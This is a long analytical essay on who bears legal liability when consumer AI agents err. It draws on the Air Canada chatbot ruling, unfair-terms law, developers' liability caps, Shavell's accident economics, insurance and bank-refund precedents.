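Air Canada learned in 2024 that a company cannot easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to give him the discount.

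British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded a customer 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. It called the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

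The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a tool that a business used to deal with its own customers. If a consumer agent gives an outsider false information, the user is in much the same position as the airline, so the case may hurt users as much as developers. The case helps users most when an agent misdescribes the developer's own product, such as by saying that it always asks before paying.

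### Unfair-terms law in the EU and the UK

Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as limits on liability for injury and some compulsory arbitration clauses. Judges must raise unfairness themselves if they have the necessary facts, so a consumer without a lawyer can still benefit.

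The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term to make it acceptable. A developer that caps its liability too low therefore risks having no cap. The new Product Liability Directive separately bans caps on claims that fall under it.

Britain has a similar fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act also bars a business from excluding its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, or from limiting its liability for a breach to less than the price of the service. For a $20 subscription, that minimum is very low, so a British user with a large loss would rely mainly on the fairness test.

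### A burst pipe in California and Germany

Suppose a woman has paid $20 a month for an agent for over a year. She asks it to cut her heating bill while she is away in January, and it turns the heating off. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing $5,000 of damage to her flat and $20,000 to her neighbour's flat below. This is property damage, so the rule on pure economic loss does not stop the neighbour from suing.

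Assume a court finds her 30 per cent responsible, because her instruction was vague, and the developer 70 per cent. Without terms of service, she would recover $3,500 of her own loss and owe $6,000 of the neighbour's. In total, she would bear $7,500 and the developer $17,500.

In California, under Anthropic's American terms, the cap would reduce the user's $3,500 claim to $120. The cap does not bind the neighbour, who could collect the full $20,000 from the developer because California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as repair costs. The developer would then use the indemnity to claim the $20,000 back from the user. She would bear $24,880 and the developer $120. If the developer had also spent $15,000 on lawyers, she would owe that too, and her total would exceed the damage to both flats.

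She would have good arguments against paying. California courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it, and Anthropic's indemnity does not mention Anthropic's own negligence. She could also argue that the clause is unconscionable. In 2014 a California appeals court refused to let a housebuilder use an indemnity to recover its legal costs from home buyers who had sued it, on the ground that this would be unconscionable.

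OpenAI's American terms do not require her to indemnify it, but her loss still depends heavily on whom the neighbour sues. If he sues OpenAI, it can recover only her 30 per cent share from her, and she bears $10,760 in total. If he sues her, which is more likely because she lives upstairs, she must pay him $20,000 and then claim $14,000 from OpenAI in contribution. OpenAI could argue that its $240 cap covers that claim as well as her own. If a court agreed, she would bear $24,760, almost as much as under an indemnity.

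OpenAI's European terms have no cap for consumers. With the same figures in euros, Anthropic's cap would be €120, and a German court would probably not enforce it. German law does not let standard terms limit liability to consumers for gross negligence or personal injury. Even for ordinary negligence, courts rarely let a company limit its liability for breaching a central duty of the contract to less than the foreseeable loss. Adding that the cap applies only as far as the law allows usually does not save the clause. The court would instead apply the Civil Code, under which a developer that breached its contract must prove that it was not at fault.

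The user would therefore recover €3,500. The developer could claim €6,000 from her towards the neighbour's loss, but a German court would probably reject an American-style indemnity because it would make a consumer pay even if she was not at fault.

| Terms and outcome | User bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| California: Anthropic's cap and indemnity both enforced | $24,880 | $120 |
| California: OpenAI's cap enforced, neighbour sues OpenAI | $10,760 | $14,240 |
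| California: OpenAI's cap enforced, neighbour sues the user, cap also limits contribution | $24,760 | $240 |
| Germany: no effective cap or indemnity | €7,500 | €17,500 |

All of these figures leave out legal costs. The German result is the same as if the developer had written no terms at all.

### Whether the terms are fair

Developers defend these terms partly on price. Anthropic states in its American terms that it would not offer the service without the limits. The developer's $17,500 share of the burst-pipe damage equals a year's fees from 73 subscribers. Developers also cannot predict whether someone will use an agent to write a shopping list or control a boiler. Because everyone pays the same subscription, cautious users would subsidise reckless ones if developers were liable.

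Developers can also argue that users control an agent's access, so the person who gave an agent access to the thermostat could have withheld it. Gear Live (2026) reports that Muse's users can set how much access each connected app gets, and Anthropic lets users disconnect Claude from an outside service at any time.

The price argument is weaker than it looks. If one subscriber in 10,000 had such an accident each year, the developer's share would cost $1.75 per subscriber a year, which it could add to its price or insure against. The woman with the burst pipe might have to pay the whole $24,880, unless her home insurance covers it.

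Users also cannot judge the risk they are accepting, because each user sees only her own agent's failures, while the developer of a cloud agent can study failures across all its users. Pandit (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint and found new concerns about responsibility and liability. The paper also notes that people do not understand such terms well. Even a user who understood them could not negotiate them, and her only alternative would be to go without the product.

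Permissions do not fully resolve this, because an agent needs access to the thermostat to do what the user asked. The developers' case is persuasive when a user has switched off a safeguard or ignored a clear warning, but much less so when the safeguard itself failed, as Operator's did.

### Refunds and cover

None of these developers appears to promise a general refund for an agent's mistakes. Meta comes closest with the purchase protections Muse offers through Link, but these would not cover harms such as a burst pipe or a libel.

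OpenAI's terms direct users with payment errors to their bank or payment provider. But Wells Fargo's new terms let the bank treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, so OpenAI and the bank could each hold the user responsible for the loss.

OpenAI indemnifies business customers who use its API or its Enterprise product against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity does not apply if, among other things, the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features. A developer could offer consumers a similar promise, such as refunding any purchase above the user's limit unless the user had turned off the confirmation step.

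## Which allocation of liability leads developers to build safer agents

A liability cap determines who pays for a burst pipe, and it also affects how much the developer spends on preventing the next one. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, built a theory of accident law on that second effect. In 1970 he argued that the law's main aim should be to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this into a test for courts. A court should assign the loss to whoever is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The court does not have to make the comparison itself.

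For an agent that runs in the cloud, that is usually the developer. It is less obvious who it is when a user has switched off a safeguard or when nobody sells the software.

### The developer's calculation

The economist Steven Shavell developed much of the standard model. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) describes someone whose activity may cause harm *h* and who can spend *x* on care to lower the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and more care is worthwhile until the last dollar spent saves only a dollar of expected harm. A developer considers its own costs, so it replaces *h* with what it expects to pay, and it adds a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than it saves in expected payments.

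In a hypothetical example, a confirmation step costs a developer $2 per user a year and cuts each user's annual chance of a $400 loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss per user falls from $8 to $2. A developer that has to pay for the whole loss will add the step, because spending $2 saves it $6.

If the terms of service cap liability at $100, adding the step lowers the developer's expected payments only from $2 to 50 cents per user. The developer would spend $2 to save $1.50, so it leaves the step out. For each user, the developer is 50 cents better off and the user is $4.50 worse off. The net loss is $4 per user, or $40 million a year across ten million users.

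The developer would add the step only if the cap exceeded about $133. For someone who has subscribed at $20 a month for a year, OpenAI's cap of $240 would be high enough in this example, but Anthropic's cap of $120 would not.

Removing the cap does not help much if few people claim. If only one user in four asks for their $400, the developer again saves just $1.50. Shavell gives a more extreme case, in which spending $1 on care would cut the chance of a $100 loss from certainty to 1 per cent. If suing costs the victim $200, nobody sues, so the injurer never spends the dollar. Victims have no reason to consider how their willingness to sue would benefit others. The estimates Shavell cites also suggest that each dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit costs at least another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

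### Four rules for the same $400

The table applies four rules to the confirmation step, assuming that there is no cap and that everyone claims.

| Rule | Developer's cost per user without the step | Developer's cost with the step | Who bears the remaining $2 of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User liability | $0 | $2 | User |
| Negligence | $6 | $2 | User |
| Strict liability | $8 | $4 | Developer |
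| Strict liability reduced for user fault | Up to $8 | Up to $4 | Developer, minus careless users' share |

Under user liability, the developer adds the step only if customers will pay for it. Shavell shows that if customers knew how risky each product was, they would count expected losses as part of its price, and companies would compete on safety without any threat of a lawsuit. If customers know only the average risk across the market, a careful company cannot charge more than a careless one, so no company takes care. Customers for AI agents are much closer to the second situation, since someone choosing between Dots and Muse would struggle to find out how often either buys the wrong thing.

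Negligence makes the developer pay only for losses that the missing step would have prevented, which come to $6 a year. That is enough to make it add the step, provided a court would recognise the step as reasonable care. To decide that, the court needs to know roughly what the step costs and how well it works. Judges can see whether an agent asks before paying, but they will find it harder to tell whether the developer tested the agent against enough hostile web pages or trained the model well. Shavell points out that negligence gives no incentive to take a precaution that courts cannot observe. Uncertainty about how much care a court will require can also lead a developer to take more care than is worthwhile.

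Strict liability avoids most of these problems. The developer pays for every loss, so it benefits from any safeguard that works, including those no court has considered. If a spending limit costing 10 cents per user would remove half of the remaining risk, a strictly liable developer saves $1 by adding it. Under negligence, a developer that already has the customary confirmation step gains nothing from looking for more safeguards until courts expect them.

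Pure strict liability gives users less reason to be careful, because they get their money back anyway. Reducing damages when the user is at fault restores some of that incentive. In Shavell's version, a careless victim recovers nothing, while most American states now reduce the award by the victim's share of the blame. Both rules require a court to judge the user's conduct, which is often easier than judging the developer's because the log should show whether the user turned off a safeguard.

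### Approval prompts as a way to shift blame

User fault is a dangerous defence if tapping "approve" is enough to establish it. Suppose a badly worded prompt reduces the risk of a $400 loss only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. The prompt prevents 40 cents of expected loss, but it can save the developer almost the full $8 if each tap makes the user liable. The developer would then have reason to spend $2 on a prompt that barely reduces harm. A court that wants safer agents should therefore consider what the prompt showed and how many others the user had seen that day. Approving "pay $900 for this chair" is better evidence of fault than approving "continue?" for the thirtieth time.

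Even good prompts take users' time. As with the peanut cake, asking for confirmation on a narrow set of orders can be worthwhile even if asking on every order is not. The developer has a reason to find that balance if it bears both the accident losses and the risk of losing irritated customers.

### Harm to strangers and withdrawn features

Even with the step in place, $2 of expected loss remains. If it falls on users who know about it, they can weigh it when deciding whether to use the agent. If it falls on strangers, such as the gym member in Melbourne, neither the user's decision nor the agent's price reflects it. Under negligence, a careful developer owes those strangers nothing, so people use agents for too many risky tasks. Strict liability adds the $2 to the developer's costs and, in a competitive market, to the price.

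Strict liability will make some features disappear. Suppose that letting an agent compete for places on waiting lists is worth $1 a year to each user but causes $2 of harm to other people. A strictly liable developer would remove the feature, and should, because the harm exceeds the benefit. If the feature were worth $5 to each user, the developer could keep it, charge for it and pay for the harm.

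Developers may also remove useful capabilities. Agents sometimes benefit strangers as well as users. Bird's agent, for example, helped report a flaw that exposed every member of the gym. But a company can charge its users only for what they themselves value. If developers must pay strangers for harm and cannot charge them for help, they may forbid their agents to investigate flaws even when investigating would do more good than harm.

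No liability rule in Shavell's model corrects everyone's behaviour at once. Making developers pay for harm discourages them from offering agents for dangerous tasks, but users who expect full compensation may give their agents more of those tasks. If users bear the loss instead, they have a reason to assign fewer dangerous tasks, but developers have less reason to avoid offering agents for them.

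### Shared liability and empty pockets

Splitting liability equally may look fair, but it can weaken the developer's incentive as much as a cap. If a developer, a model maker, a cloud host and a user each pay a quarter of the $400 regardless of fault, adding the step saves the developer only $1.50, so the developer again leaves it out. The three companies could solve this with a contract in which the other two help pay for the step, but a user can't join that negotiation. Negligence handles shared control better, at least in theory, because a company faces the whole loss if it was the only one that failed to take care.

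A defendant who cannot pay has a similarly weak incentive. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* studies products whose users injure other people. It finds that users should bear the loss alone, for efficiency, if they can afford to pay, but that if all users have the same limited means, the best rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. Under that rule, a user with $5,000 who owed a neighbour $20,000 would pay $5,000 and the developer would pay $15,000.

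Hay and Spier's case for user liability is less persuasive for agents, because it suits products whose users decide how to use them, and an agent's user often decides very little. A back-up payer is still useful when the user was careless and has no money, although Hay and Spier warn that this can distort the product's safety when some users are much richer than others.

Liability is hardest to assign well when the agent is open-source. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that Steinberger announced he would join OpenAI and hand OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to a foundation. Whoever maintains free software can't raise its price to cover damages and may have few assets, so strict liability might stop them from publishing it. People could then keep using old copies with no one fixing the flaws. The company that sells access to the model is better placed to pay when the maintainer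 can't, since it earns money from each request and can train the model to refuse dangerous ones. But it did not choose the agent's permissions, and there is no seller to sue when users run free models on their own computers.

### The argument over strict liability

Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share when their own choices contributed to the harm. In her academic work, she has argued for strict liability by analogy with an employer's responsibility for employees. She has also suggested that courts can treat it as generally foreseeable that AI will sometimes fail to follow human intentions, even if nobody foresaw the particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps establish that a developer owed a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show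 how a court should divide fault between the developer and the user.

Calo's prediction that courts will require negligence is partly about judges' habits. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that courts usually impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shopping agents are not dangerous in the way explosives are, and agents become more common every month. Shavell considers the requirement that an activity be uncommon a mistake, because it exempts harmful activities from strict liability when many people engage in them.

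Calo told Axios that negligence can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But claimants must show what reasonable care looks like while the industry is still working that out. This should become easier as products converge on the same safeguards, and it is already much easier for confirmation before payment.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start from a different problem. Many legal rules depend on intent, and software has none, so a company might escape those rules by letting software act for it. In a 2024 essay, they describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and propose holding the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. They argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. In defamation,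 they would compare a false statement by an AI to a defective product instead of a journalist's mistake. That would remove the advantage that the actual malice rule gives to a user who never reads what their agent publishes.

Desai and Riedl reply that agents are more controlled than this description implies, because sellers' systems and the model's training already restrict them. Such restrictions can reduce the benefit of further precautions. If a shop's own payment checks had already cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent, a confirmation step that brought it down to 0.5 per cent would save only 40 cents, and no rule should encourage the developer to spend $2 on it. But a shop's payment checks would not prevent a deal like the one in Davos, a libel or a break-in.

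### Punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability because AI could cause disasters too large for any company to pay for. In a 2024 article, he argues that the threat of a lawsuit after such a disaster would not deter the company, because it would already be bankrupt. He would therefore treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that arose from the same kind of failure, even if the company had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

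Suppose, for example, that a model's tendency to exploit security flaws causes 10,000 minor incidents for every disaster costing $10 billion. Spreading the disaster's cost over those incidents would add $1 million to the award for each, so a case like the one in Melbourne would be worth suing over. The proposal's weakness is that the award depends almost entirely on a guess about a disaster that has not happened, and a jury could choose a figure a hundred times too high or too low.

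Shavell's case for extra damages is narrower: they should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes paying. If an injurer pays in only a fraction *q* of the cases in which it should, multiplying the damages by 1/*q* restores the right incentive. For example, if only one user in four claims for a $400 loss, each claimant should receive $1,600. Otherwise, he thinks, damages above the actual harm generally make companies too cautious and lead them to offer too little of their products.

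American courts have occasionally reasoned in this way. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld awards of $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages to each of two guests bitten by bedbugs at a motel whose managers had known about the infestation and kept renting out rooms. The court noted that each injury was small and that the motel might often go unpunished. But the Supreme Court had said that same year that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, except where especially bad conduct causes a small loss. That exception might apply to a developer that hid a known fault, but it would not apply to one whose agent made an unintended error, even if few of its users brought claims.

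### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows specified practices. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has proposed that government-licensed private bodies certify AI developers that volunteer. Certification would protect these developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 that would shield developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using AI, if the developers disclose enough about how their systems work.

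Neither proposal fits a consumer agent well. Ball's covers misuse, but Fowler did not misuse Operator. Lummis's covers professionals, not consumers. A version for agents could make a developer immune if its product had spending limits, asked for confirmation before irreversible acts and kept a complete action log.

Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies will adopt safeguards sooner if they know what the law requires. Small developers would benefit most, because they cannot afford years of litigation to find out. Ohio has taken a similar approach since 2018, giving businesses a defence to some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised cyber-security framework. Ayres and Balkin favour something like a copyright safe harbour for AI companies that take a set of reasonable steps against infringement.

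In the $400 example, a safe harbour that lists the confirmation step works about as well as a negligence rule. But the developer has no reason to add the 10-cent spending limit if the list omits it, and someone has to keep the list up to date as agents change every few months. How well the safe harbour works also depends on who writes the list, and the people who know most about agents mostly work for the companies that want the protection. A presumption of reasonable care would be safer than immunity, because a victim could still rebut it by showing that the developer knew the listed safeguards were failing.

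### What insurance does to the incentive

When a developer is insured against liability, its incentive to build a safer agent depends on what the insurer can observe, because the insurer pays for the harm. If an insurer can check that an agent has the confirmation step and lowers the premium by $6 per user, the developer adds the step just as it would without insurance. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, Shavell expects it to sell only partial cover, so that the developer still pays part of any loss.

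Companies with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim is paying mostly to cover $90,000 that they could never have paid themselves. One solution is to make insurance compulsory, as most places do for drivers, and Weil supports this for advanced AI. Compulsory insurance works best if insurers can measure the risk, because otherwise it removes the last reason an uninsured company had to be careful.

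The risk is hard to measure. Li, an actuary, notes that agents behave unpredictably and leave little record of what they did and why. He gives the example of an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. An insurer with no data on such mistakes has to guess how common they will be.

Many insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks that they can't estimate. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026. Businesses buy these policies to cover injuries, property damage and some claims such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in late 2025 that the industry could absorb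 a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single fault that caused thousands of losses at once. A bad update to a popular agent could be such a fault.

These exclusions affect developers unequally. A giant company can pay ordinary claims itself, so it keeps the full incentive to prevent them. One serious accident might bankrupt a startup without cover, so the startup would have little reason to guard against anything worse. Customers and investors may push it to buy specialist insurance. Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold policies through a startup called Armilla. These policies can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so the insurer has something to measure and the developer has a reason to submit to testing.

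Home insurance will not help ordinary users much. It commonly covers accidental injury to other people and damage to their property, so it might pay for a neighbour's flooded flat, but it usually does not cover a promise to pay for a sponsorship.

### Cash machines in America and Britain

Cash machines provided an early test of the theory outside AI. Ross Anderson's 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes how American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States, a court believed a customer over her bank's experts, and federal rules then made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks denied that their systems could be wrong. They told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

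Anderson argues that the American rule encouraged banks to invest in encryption and cameras. The rule also led to some false claims, but these cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. British banks reportedly spent more on security but suffered more fraud because they spent the money less effectively.

Anderson's explanation is mostly about information. When a British bank's employee stole a customer's card and PIN, the withdrawals usually appeared near the customer's home, which the bank took as proof that the customer had been careless. Because staff turned complainants away and nobody kept central records, the banks could not see patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a government minister said errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. During later litigation that estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000.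 At that rate, about a quarter of people using a cash machine weekly for 50 years would experience an error.

This comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the two countries also differed in other ways. Anderson relied on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements from victims and published material, and he was advising customers who were suing the banks. The gap between the countries may have been more in practice than in law, because British banks formally admitted in that litigation in 1993 that they had to prove a customer had authorised a withdrawal.

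The lesson about information applies well to agents. A developer that must pay for unwanted purchases has to count them, while one that can blame the user may never find out how many there are. The American rule itself is harder to copy, because whether an agent misunderstood "a good chair" is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a customer withdrew $100. People who regret a purchase will be tempted to blame the agent, so false claims would probably cost more than they did with cash machines. A reliable log of the agent's actions would help limit such claims.

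### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

A more recent British policy resembles developer liability more closely. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic transfer (authorised push payment, or APP, fraud). The customer's bank and the bank that received the money normally split the cost equally. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, a bank can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was particularly careless. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned to limit refunds to £415,000, but reduced the limit to £85,000 after some banks objected. Unlike a $100 cap, that limit is far above most losses, so it barely weakens banks' incentive to prevent fraud.

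The regulator (PSR) commissioned a review from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which estimated that the policy had reduced fraud losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 per cent across all claims, and reached 97 per cent for those the rule covers. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst, as one would expect if the rule gave lax banks a new reason to act.

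Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) concludes that the refund rule was a significant reason for banks' stronger controls, but not the only one. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026), the regulator reported no evidence of firms leaving the market or of significant moral hazard, where customers take more risks because someone else pays for their losses.

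However, more recent figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) show that APP losses rose by 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. This is consistent with the review, which assessed how much worse fraud would have been without the rule and covered a narrower set of payments. Still, making banks pay has not brought the problem under control. One reason may be that banks cannot stop the scams where they start. About two thirds begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), and the refund rule does not make the platforms contribute.

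For agents, the British evidence is strongest against the claim that users will stop taking care if they are compensated. It also shows that a company can respond to liability even when the customer made the payment. Developers have more control over their agents than banks have over fraudsters, so the same incentive might achieve more. But British banks are regulated, solvent and few, so the rule is easy to enforce against them. The review does not indicate how the rule would work for a free program with an anonymous user. Prompt injection would raise the same problem as the technology platforms do, because the harmful text is on a website that the developer does not run.

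### Medical implants and the cost to innovation

Developers warn that liability will stop them from building useful things. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a similar case. In 1990 the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a rich company that had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. DuPont and other large suppliers of plastics and silicone decided the small market for permanent implants was not worth the risk, and stopped selling to it.

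Galasso and Luo compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after this shock. Patenting on implants fell by about a third relative to the other devices, but innovation in the plastics did not change significantly. The suppliers had many other customers, so the implant makers suffered most. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting suppliers of implant materials from most of these claims.

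The comparison is careful, but it counts patents and provides little evidence on whether patients became safer or lost treatments they needed. It is most relevant to companies in DuPont's position. A model maker that earns a few cents when someone's home-made agent cancels a stranger's booking might well stop serving such agents if it had to pay for all the harm they caused. The author of a free software component might stop offering it even sooner. OpenAI and Meta have much less reason to abandon the market for Dots and Muse, because each company designs the whole product, cares about its success, and can raise its price.

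Liability can also create demand for safer technology. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that American states which limited claims against doctors and hospitals later produced fewer medical-device patents. One explanation is that doctors who face fewer claims are less eager to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. Developers might similarly buy better tools for checking an agent's actions if they had to pay for the harm those actions caused.
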